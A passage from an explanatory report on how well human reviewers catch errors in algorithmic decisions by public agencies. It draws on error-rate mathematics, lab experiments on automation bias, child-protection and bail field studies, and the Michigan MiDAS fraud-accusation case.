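Even with good information, reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for software security, building on older work about programs that check one another. The share of cases in which an error occurs and the checker misses it equals the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two, which is positive when errors and misses tend to occur in the same cases. As evidence that this happens, Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the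 same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

In another invented example, half of an agency's million cases are simple, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, and half are complicated, with an error rate of 3.5 percent. Reviewers miss 10 percent of the errors in the simple cases and 70 percent in the complicated ones. After review, 12,500 of the 20,000 errors remain, a catch rate of 37.5 percent. An estimate based on the average error rate of 2 percent and the average miss rate of 40 percent would give only 8,000 remaining errors and a catch rate of 60 percent, because it ignores the fact that most of the errors are in the cases where reviewers miss the most.

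In the examples so far, each correction fixes one case. But if one faulty rule causes thousands of errors, a reviewer who spots the pattern and can get the rule changed may do more good than all the other reviewers correcting files one at a time.

### Strictness and skill

Telling reviewers to be more critical when an agency finds them too passive can backfire, and signal detection theory explains why. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong results from correct ones, from their response bias, which is how readily they call a result wrong.

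In a simple model, each file makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Wrong results raise more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some honest claims look strange and some errors look ordinary. The reviewer overrides any result that raises suspicion above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also overrides more correct decisions.

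Suppose that suspicion follows a bell curve for correct decisions and another for wrong ones, with the same spread, which is a common simplification. The reviewers in the main example catch 60 percent of errors and wrongly change 3 percent of correct decisions. If they became more cautious and wrongly changed only 1 percent, their catch rate would drop to about 42 percent, and about 21,300 decisions would be wrong, still slightly more than without review. The threshold that leaves the fewest errors, about 17,400, has these reviewers catching only 22 percent of the software's errors and wrongly changing about one correct decision in 500.

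So if errors are rare and all equally serious, reviewers with this level of sensitivity should rarely override the software, and even if they follow that policy, they reduce its errors by only about 13 percent. If wrong refusals matter more than wrong payments, they should override refusals more readily. A warning about automation bias, or a manager's reprimand for missing an error, may change only the threshold. To improve their sensitivity, reviewers need things that help them tell the two groups apart, such as the claimant's own documents, practice in deciding claims, and enough time to read.

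### How to tell whether review is real

The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Inspectors often look for something easier to verify. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of testing oversight under the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist of items such as training for the overseer or a stop button. The other is a trial in which overseers monitor a system while researchers record whether the overseers detect errors and override them correctly. An agency could pass the whole checklist even if its reviewers nearly doubled the number of errors, as those in the example above do.

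An agency can measure the catch rate by seeding errors, which means mixing results it knows are wrong into the reviewers' normal files. At an error rate of 2 percent, it would have to recheck about 10,000 ordinary files to find 200 errors, but it can seed 200 directly. It must also include files it has confirmed are correct, or reviewers who object to everything will score well. In 1,000 correct files, a false-override rate of 1.2 percent would produce about 12 wrong changes, and a rate of 3 percent would produce about 30.

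Seeding has drawbacks. The agency has to remove the false results before they affect anyone. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes comparing a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors with its miss rate on errors seeded independently. In the example with simple and complicated cases, reviewers would miss 40 percent of errors seeded evenly across all the files but 62.5 percent of the system's own errors.

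It also helps to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's output. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the output first is no longer independent of it. If reviewers often reach a different answer alone but accept the software's result once they see it, the software is influencing them. That influence could be good or bad, so the agency still needs to know which answer was right. Each of these reviews takes as long as an ordinary decision, so the method is more practical for a sample than for every case. DWP hides the risk rating from its employees, a partial version of this method that it can use on every request it refers.

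The override rate is the easiest measure to get, because most systems already record it. To interpret it, the agency also needs the software's error rate, which it can estimate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases from scratch. If the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases and reviewers change 0.5 percent of results, they must be missing at least three-quarters of the errors. If they change 4 percent, at least half of their changes must be mistakes. An override rate of 2 percent doesn't mean reviewers are catching the errors, because they could be changing the wrong cases. In the main example they change 41,400 results, and only 29 percent of those changes are right.

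All these measures require knowing the correct decision. The law and a payslip usually settle whether someone meets an income threshold. It is harder to say whether a person is fit for work, or whether a child is at risk. Under the AI Act, overseers also have to protect fundamental rights, and Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether overseers would have to follow the software provider's idea of fairness. They add that views of the right outcome can change over time. Where qualified people disagree about the correct decision, they will also disagree about the error rate, the catch rate and the false-override rate.

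Nobody can work out *d* and *f* for a particular office from theory either. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect people to miss rare errors, but her evidence comes mostly from plants and aircraft, and a benefits official with a payslip and half an hour may do much better. The false-override rate matters just as much. With a 60 percent catch rate, reviewers who wrongly change 1 percent of correct decisions reduce the total from 20,000 errors to 17,800, while those who wrongly change 3 percent raise it to 37,400. A manager watching the two groups would probably not notice the difference. Research on these questions is still at an early stage, and Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, describe their seminar as an attempt to establish a science of the subject.

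## Experiments on people who check algorithmic advice

Experimenters can control which advice people see and who it seems to come from, so they can separate explanations that look the same in an agency's records. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested two reasons why officials might accept bad advice, automation bias and selective adherence. Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes.

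### Automation bias and selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had participants in the Netherlands judge a teacher's performance. Participants saw a prediction about the teacher and evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that the first group followed the prediction more often, as it should have if people defer to machines in particular.

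The experiment compared two sources of advice, so it can't show that people are good at catching errors. Someone who believes whatever a machine or a colleague tells them would show no automation bias in this test but would still be a poor reviewer.

In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow predictions that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform badly. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

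Selective adherence by reviewers can create unequal treatment that the software did not produce. Suppose software wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 majority teachers and 100 minority teachers. If reviewers correct 60 of the errors about majority teachers and 40 of those about minority teachers, 40 majority teachers and 60 minority teachers are left with a wrong result.

In the third experiment, Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were unusually alert to discrimination because the study came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Civil servants may also differ from the general public regardless of the scandal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the scandal was the cause, this alertness may fade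 as people forget it.

### Risk scores and competing goals

Green and Yiling Chen also ran experiments in which lay people used risk scores in simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government loans. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, their main result was that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other considerations, which can undermine a policy's goals even when predictions become more accurate.

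An official deciding on an advance payment, for example, has to consider both the chance of fraud and the harm to a family left without money. A fraud score measures only the first. The official may become better at predicting fraud and still refuse too many honest people. The review formula doesn't capture this problem because it classes each decision as simply right or wrong.

Fear of blame could have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who minds a mistake more if it went against a recommendation. A doctor might order an unnecessary test because missing a diagnosis would feel worse if software had recommended the test. In the model, such people follow recommendations more closely, and their decisions get worse because they make less use of their own knowledge, which is the main reason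 to have a reviewer. Although the model has no experimental data behind it, it suggests a risk for agencies that require staff to justify overrides but not approvals.

### Whether reviewers correct discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran a large experiment on discrimination in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and their choice of how much to pay back stood in for creditworthiness.

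The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how well an applicant had done. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. They were right about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 91 or 92 percent for the generic models. These figures may be too high because the researchers did not test either kind of model on a separate set of applicants.

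Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, and others had advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

| Advice | Professionals | Gender bias in their choices | Nationality bias in their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
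| Fair model | 474 | Disappeared | Remained |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so they could see an applicant losing marks for being a woman. The experiment had no group that used the generic model without the warning, so the warning may still have had some effect.

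The professionals did not follow either model closely. They chose the applicant with the higher overall grade only about 55 percent of the time, even when the gap was two points. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and those with a model earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

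Advice that people largely ignored could still reverse the gender bias in their choices, probably because the generic model consistently favoured men, while professionals departed from its advice in different directions. A small but consistent influence can change the overall result even if it rarely decides an individual case.

Gaudeul and colleagues also report that professionals followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. This could happen without selective adherence, because a manager who prefers men will often agree with a model that favors men even if the manager ignores it. In support of this simpler explanation, the study found that professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with no model.

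EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission policy unit, concludes in its summary of the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first conclusion fits the results, but the second depends on what the professionals' choices are compared with. The generic model would probably have favoured men more strongly if it had made every choice, so the professionals probably reduced its bias, though they also lost most of the benefit of its predictions.

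The payment scheme also matters, because it rewarded professionals for choosing applicants who did well but not for treating men and women equally. An agency that told its reviewers to correct discrimination, and checked whether they did, might get better results. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

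### Whether people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 recent experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

On average, the combination scored lower than the better partner alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the better partner's average score would beat about 59 percent of the combination's scores. The gap is modest, but an agency that pays for review usually expects an improvement.

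The comparison is demanding because a combination that beats the person but not the software still counts as a loss, even though the advice helped the person. It is the right comparison for an agency that already has the software, because the agency needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves decisions.

People and AI working together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Agencies often justify automation by saying that software is more accurate than staff. If they are right, these experiments suggest that routine review may make the results worse. If staff are more accurate, review is more likely to help, but it is less clear why the software should make the first decision.

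An average over such varied experiments isn't enough to determine what will happen in a particular office, especially one where reviewers have information the software lacks.

### Measures that might help reviewers

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice is one of the more promising measures. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. Their paper, *To Trust or to Think*, reported that these functions reduced over-reliance on AI compared with showing an explanation. Over-reliance meant accepting wrong recommendations, so people caught a larger share of them. However, people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An agency that chose software by asking staff what they liked might therefore reject the version that worked best.

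*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a system that gave advice only some of the time. Participants first made their own prediction of risk. The system was trained to give advice when the algorithm was more accurate than that prediction, and to withhold advice that would mislead. Participants responded more to this occasional advice than others did to constant advice.

People who saw advice on every case also began to imitate it. Even the predictions they made before seeing the advice on a case came to resemble the algorithm's past predictions. Some of this was useful learning, but the authors warn that people may also absorb the algorithm's biases and weaknesses. This is a problem for agencies that measure review by comparing a reviewer's first answer with the software's output, because months of seeing that output may already have shaped the first answer.

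Both methods lose much of the labour saving because the reviewer has to decide each case first. Selective advice also needs a system that can identify when the reviewer is likely to be wrong, which a simple benefit formula can't do.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), citing earlier research, reports that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions, and that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. An agency could therefore give reviewers more time on complex files, though it would need more staff or have to review fewer cases. It would also have to hold reviewers accountable for approvals as well as overrides, or they could protect themselves by always agreeing with the software.

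The evidence for explanations and warnings is weaker. Green cited studies against explanations, and the Commission's experiment gave people both an explanation and a warning without making them any more wary of the discriminatory model. These findings matter because the AI Act requires overseers to be made aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards used to apply the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, to give providers more guidance than the Act's one-line definition.

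Most of this research came before agencies had language models to advise staff. Later experiments suggest the older concerns still apply. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study of hiring, found that biased recommendations from language models changed users' decisions.

### Which cases reach a reviewer

In the experiments above, every participant received a case to examine. In practice, an agency may send reviewers only the results that the software marks as uncertain, as in the earlier example of 50,000 doubtful cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how much that selection depends on how a language model is set up.

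Yorke used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tried eight set-ups that differed in, for example, whether the instructions included examples or whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. All eight were about equally accurate, matching the human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 percent of questions, but 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up.

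She then applied a review rule to each set-up. The software scored each label from the probability the model gave to a topic code, and the rule referred any label that scored below 0.99 for review. It referred 36 percent of the labels under the standard set-up, but only 0.9 percent when the model reasoned step by step before answering. The highest share for any set-up was 41 percent.

Counting a label as wrong if it differs from the human coders' choice, the rule referred about 65 percent of the wrong labels to reviewers under the standard set-up and fewer than 3 percent under the step-by-step set-up. Even perfect reviewers could not have corrected more than those shares. An agency that changed the model's instructions could therefore lose nearly all the benefit of review, even if its rule, staff and overall accuracy stayed the same.

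Another way to find doubtful cases is to run several set-ups and send a person the cases where the set-ups disagree. This would have sent a person 291 questions, including a little under half of those the standard set-up labelled wrongly. On 191 other questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders gave a different one. The set-ups often made the same mistakes because they all used the same model.

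Yorke acknowledges several limits of the experiment. It covered one task and one model, and no person reviewed the labels. The step-by-step result may come partly from how the software extracted the score, because it sometimes read a probability from the model's reasoning instead of its final answer. The human coders could also be wrong. For one question about a refuge for women facing domestic violence, the coders gave the label Law and Crime and three of the set-ups gave Social Welfare, and both labels are reasonable. Sorting parliamentary questions is also quite different from deciding a benefit claim. The experiment therefore can't show what share of cases a benefits agency would refer, but it gives agencies a good reason to retest the referral rule whenever they change a model's settings.

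### Why the results differ

Some experiments find that people rely on algorithms too much, and others that they rely on them too little. Part of the difference comes from expertise. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes experiments in which members of the public preferred advice from an algorithm to the same advice from a person when estimating something from an image, predicting which songs would be popular and guessing whether couples would like each other. When 119 researchers who study judgement tried to predict the result for couples, they expected the opposite.

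The study's 70 national security professionals, who regularly made forecasts, relied on algorithmic advice less than its 301 lay people did, and heavily discounted advice from any source. The professionals in the Commission's experiment also made little use of their models. Experienced caseworkers may therefore be more likely to override good advice than to accept bad advice, and an experiment on lay people could mislead an agency about which problem to expect.

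The task determines whether a person has anything to add. In the Dutch experiments, participants had evidence that contradicted the prediction, which gave them a reason to reject it. In the Commission's experiment, professionals saw the same characteristics the model used, and their attempts to improve on its advice mostly cost them money.

Incentives differ as well. Someone paid for correct predictions has a reason to follow a good model, while someone who must defend a decision in public may read the file more carefully, or may follow the software to protect themselves. Experiments also tend to measure different things. An overall rate of adherence, like an agency's override rate, doesn't show whether the advice people rejected was right or wrong.

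### What the laboratory leaves out

Each professional in the Commission's experiment made 12 choices. A benefits official may check that many files in a morning, every working day for years, and still have a backlog. People become complacent as they get used to software that is nearly always right, and a short experiment gives them little time to do so. In the Dutch experiments, the advice contradicted the other evidence that participants saw, whereas most of the results an official checks are correct.

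Experiments also leave out managers. Participants who spend an extra five minutes on a case do not miss a target, and nobody asks them why they disagreed with the computer. The professionals interviewed after the Commission's experiment said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a manager's instructions could easily matter more than the design of the screen.

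The consequences in these experiments are also small. Professionals in the hiring task earned an average of €6.00, and those in the lending task €4.40. No applicant lost a real job or loan because of their choices. A caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal may leave someone unable to pay rent, and one who wrongly overturns a refusal may face an investigation for paying a fraudulent claim. These pressures could make officials more careful than participants in an experiment, or more inclined to accept the software's recommendation. To find out which, researchers have to study people at work, as they did in a randomised trial in child protection.

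## Field studies of reviewers in working agencies

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and can't visit every family. Staff have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each report. Several agencies now give them a risk score to help, which has let researchers study professionals who use software when making decisions with serious consequences.

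### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a 17-month trial that began in November 2020 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For a randomly chosen set of households, they could also open a score from 1 to 20 that estimated each child's chance of entering foster care within two years. A household that was reported again kept its original assignment.

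The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency and left out the new allegation. Staff could look up nearly all the same records themselves. Nobody had to use the score, but teams wrote it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, which the staff had not seen and the software had not used. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. When staff had access to the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear a little under 5 percent of the time if the score had no effect). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the others.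 Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child.

The agency investigated about 30 percent of families whether or not its teams saw the score, but teams that saw it chose better. When a team dismissed a report, the child later came to less harm if the team had seen the score. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with the score, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

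The statistical evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. None of the six kinds of visit showed a statistically significant fall at the 5 percent level, and the fall in injuries had a *p*-value of 0.068. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar estimates, the weakest with a *p*-value of 0.10. The trial is also part of a research programme led by people who developed the tool, although the developers could not influence the hospital records used as a measure.

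Staff with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often. In their notes, they mentioned siblings and custody arrangements more often, and for children with a longer history they wrote more about what was new or urgent. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes or the team talked for at least 15 minutes.

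The effects on inequality are less certain. In the control group, girls, Hispanic children, Black children and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller when staff had the score, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in their use of a statistics program.

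They also found that staff without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. This gap almost disappeared when staff could see the score. However, only 170 children in the sample were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

### The comparison with an algorithm alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself, because state law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They used the control group and made a different assumption for each kind of case:

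- Where staff had made the same choice as this rule, they used the child's actual outcome.
- Where staff had investigated and the rule would not have, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done the child no harm. This favours the algorithm.
- Where staff had dismissed the report and the rule would have investigated, they subtracted a fixed benefit from the child's actual harm, and tried a range of values for it.

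Staff with the score did better than this rule for all realistic values of the benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule is also a weak comparison because it does not use the new allegation. It could dismiss a clear report of sexual abuse because the child had no history with the agency. A program designed to make the decision would presumably use the allegation if it could.

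The estimate of who would be investigated needs fewer assumptions. Following the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did on their own, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for the children in those families.

The trial's main result is therefore about people who make a decision with or without a score. A benefits agency that promises human review usually starts with the software's decision and adds a person to check it. The trial's only evidence on that arrangement is the estimate above, which depends on its assumptions.

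A second trial also found benefits, though staff used the score differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Later reports are a less reliable measure than hospital visits because they depend on who notices a problem and contacts the agency. In Colorado, hospital visits fell but later reports did not change significantly.

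### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Neither trial tested what staff do when the score is wrong. A fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool made it possible to study this. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software showed staff scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

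The tool labelled a report a "mandatory" investigation if it scored any child's risk of removal at 18 or more out of 20, but staff could dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with this label. Among reports that would not have had the label if the score had been calculated correctly, they investigated 57 percent and dismissed the other 43 percent. The 43 percent does not exactly measure how often staff caught errors, because a family whose correct score is 17 may still need a visit.

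Staff did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those the software had underestimated and about 30 percent of the others. Of the families they visited, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and 15 percent of the others. The staff who answered the calls had evidently noticed real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

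The study suggests several reasons for this. Staff could see the correct records in the county's data system, even when the tool had misread them. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. The tool gave no explanation for its score, and an explanation might have persuaded them not to look further. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not change these conditions to see which one mattered.

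Experience may be the hardest of them to preserve. Cheng found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that less experienced staff at a child abuse hotline followed the tool's scores more closely than senior staff who had worked there before it was introduced. This fits Bainbridge's concern about operators who have never run the plant by hand. The finding doesn't show that the newer staff made worse decisions, since following the score is often right.

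In Allegheny County, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse, in a 2026 article written with developers of the tool, found smaller gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home.

### How caseworkers discuss a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to study what staff thought of the software, which records of decisions don't show. The teams discussed 207 reports, and some teams had access to a score much like the one in the Colorado trial.

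Staff accepted scores that matched the team's own view, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned one. Staff ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as useless.

When the score disagreed with the team, staff explained it away, arguing that the software put too much weight on old history or a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context such as a family's existing contact with a social worker. Some of these criticisms were correct, because the model did not use the current report. But the staff were guessing about much of the rest, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a score of 16 led a worker to ask colleagues to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to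 alert the colleagues already reviewing the family.

This pattern resembles selective adherence, although here the prior belief was a judgement about one family and not a stereotype. It also raises doubts about the advice to make reviewers decide before they see the software's output. Staff in Douglas County reached an initial decision before looking at the score, and by then they had a position to defend. In the Colorado trial, somebody read out the allegation, then the team looked at the score and discussed what to do. The order may help explain why the score was more useful there, but the counties differed in other ways, and the Douglas meetings took place soon after the county introduced the tool.

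Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision, and concluded that staff seldom changed their minds because of it. The Colorado trial found almost the same thing, but children there were better off. A score can therefore improve decisions even when staff don't follow it, and the transcripts can't show whether the Douglas teams were right to dismiss the scores they disliked.

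### Reviewers who made things worse

American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial often receive a recommendation, based on a risk score, that they can override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. But a court that gives every judge the same discretion also gets the worse results of the 90 percent.

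Judges also override recommendations unevenly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where some cases came with a recommendation for leniency. Among borderline cases, the recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. It also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed it more than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that an earlier version of the study found that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

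Albright suggests that judges became more lenient partly because the recommendation protected them from blame if a released defendant caused trouble. Electoral pressure can make judges stricter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. The extra detention hardly changed pretrial misconduct.

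Judges may catch only one kind of error, which an average catch rate would conceal. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly lenient.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London police trials of live facial recognition for an independent report in 2019. The software produced 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26, but four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Police stopped the other 22, of whom eight were the right person and 14 were the wrong one. Officers therefore accepted about three times as many matches as were confirmed correct. This looks like a failure of review, although they did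 reject more than a third of the software's matches.

If all 16 rejections were correct, which nobody could check, the officers caught about half of the software's errors. This was far better than no review, but the software was wrong so often that nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped had still been misidentified. The officers had to compare two pictures of a face while the person walked away, and could learn little more until they stopped that person.

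### Why Poland's override rate is hard to interpret

In 2014, Poland began using a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Employment office staff could change a person's profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, publicised official figures showing that staff did so in 0.58 percent of cases.

This figure alone cannot prove that the staff were rubber stamps, as critics often say it does, because the software's error rate is unknown. If the software was wrong 0.5 percent of the time, an override rate of 0.58 percent is about what good reviewers would produce. If it was wrong 20 percent of the time, staff missed at least 97 percent of its errors. The critics may well be right, since staff reportedly had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and believed the computer to be objective.

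High override rates are equally ambiguous. Allegheny staff dismissed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, and there is evidence that they were often right. Judges frequently rejected their software's recommendations, and mostly did worse as a result. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the review, such as the corrected scores in Allegheny County or the identity checks in London.

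### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment software, MiDAS, is one of the few large failures with separate figures for decisions that involved staff, because the state's unemployment agency later rechecked tens of thousands of decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, the software looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and employers' records, and decided many of the cases by itself. Government Technology reports that it also reopened cases dating back to 2007, whose records the agency had converted from an older system.

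The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from the first check. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the software had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 findings the state rechecked were false. The rate covers only this first group of cases, though people often apply it to every MiDAS accusation.

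Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to examine the remaining fraud cases. In January 2017, the agency agreed to include cases in which staff had taken part, and announced this in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). It published the final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

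| How the agency first decided the case | Fraud findings rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The table shows that the agency later withdrew almost 10,000 of the accusations that staff had handled. It doesn't show that investigators cut the error rate in half, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger or weaker from the start. The table also includes only accusations that investigators let stand. If they had dismissed thousands of others, those cases would not appear, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of wrong accusations investigators caught.

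Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, if someone earned $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the last three, averaging would assign them $500 in wages for every week of the quarter. They would then seem to have hidden income while collecting benefits.

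An investigator who followed the agency's practice would confirm this accusation, however carefully they read the file, because averaging was the agency's rule. The agency stopped relying on it after the US Department of Labor disallowed it. To check the accusation, investigators needed weekly wage records, which employers were often reluctant to supply.

In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. A phone call at the time might have prevented some of these accusations. A further 7.5 percent involved information that arrived after the original decision and sat on file.

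The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. These reversals still mattered because the fraud accusation triggered the penalties. The 85 and 44 percent figures therefore measure how often fraud findings were unsupported, not how often benefits were miscalculated. They also leave out 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal.

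The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015 and gave the work to trained staff. An agreement in a federal lawsuit made this change binding, as the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Refunds did not cover all the harm, so claimants also sued for damages. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* quotes Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who filed the state case in 2015, as worrying that some claimants would never have a remedy. The state resisted for years, but in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their state constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to settle.

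### When software chooses whom to examine

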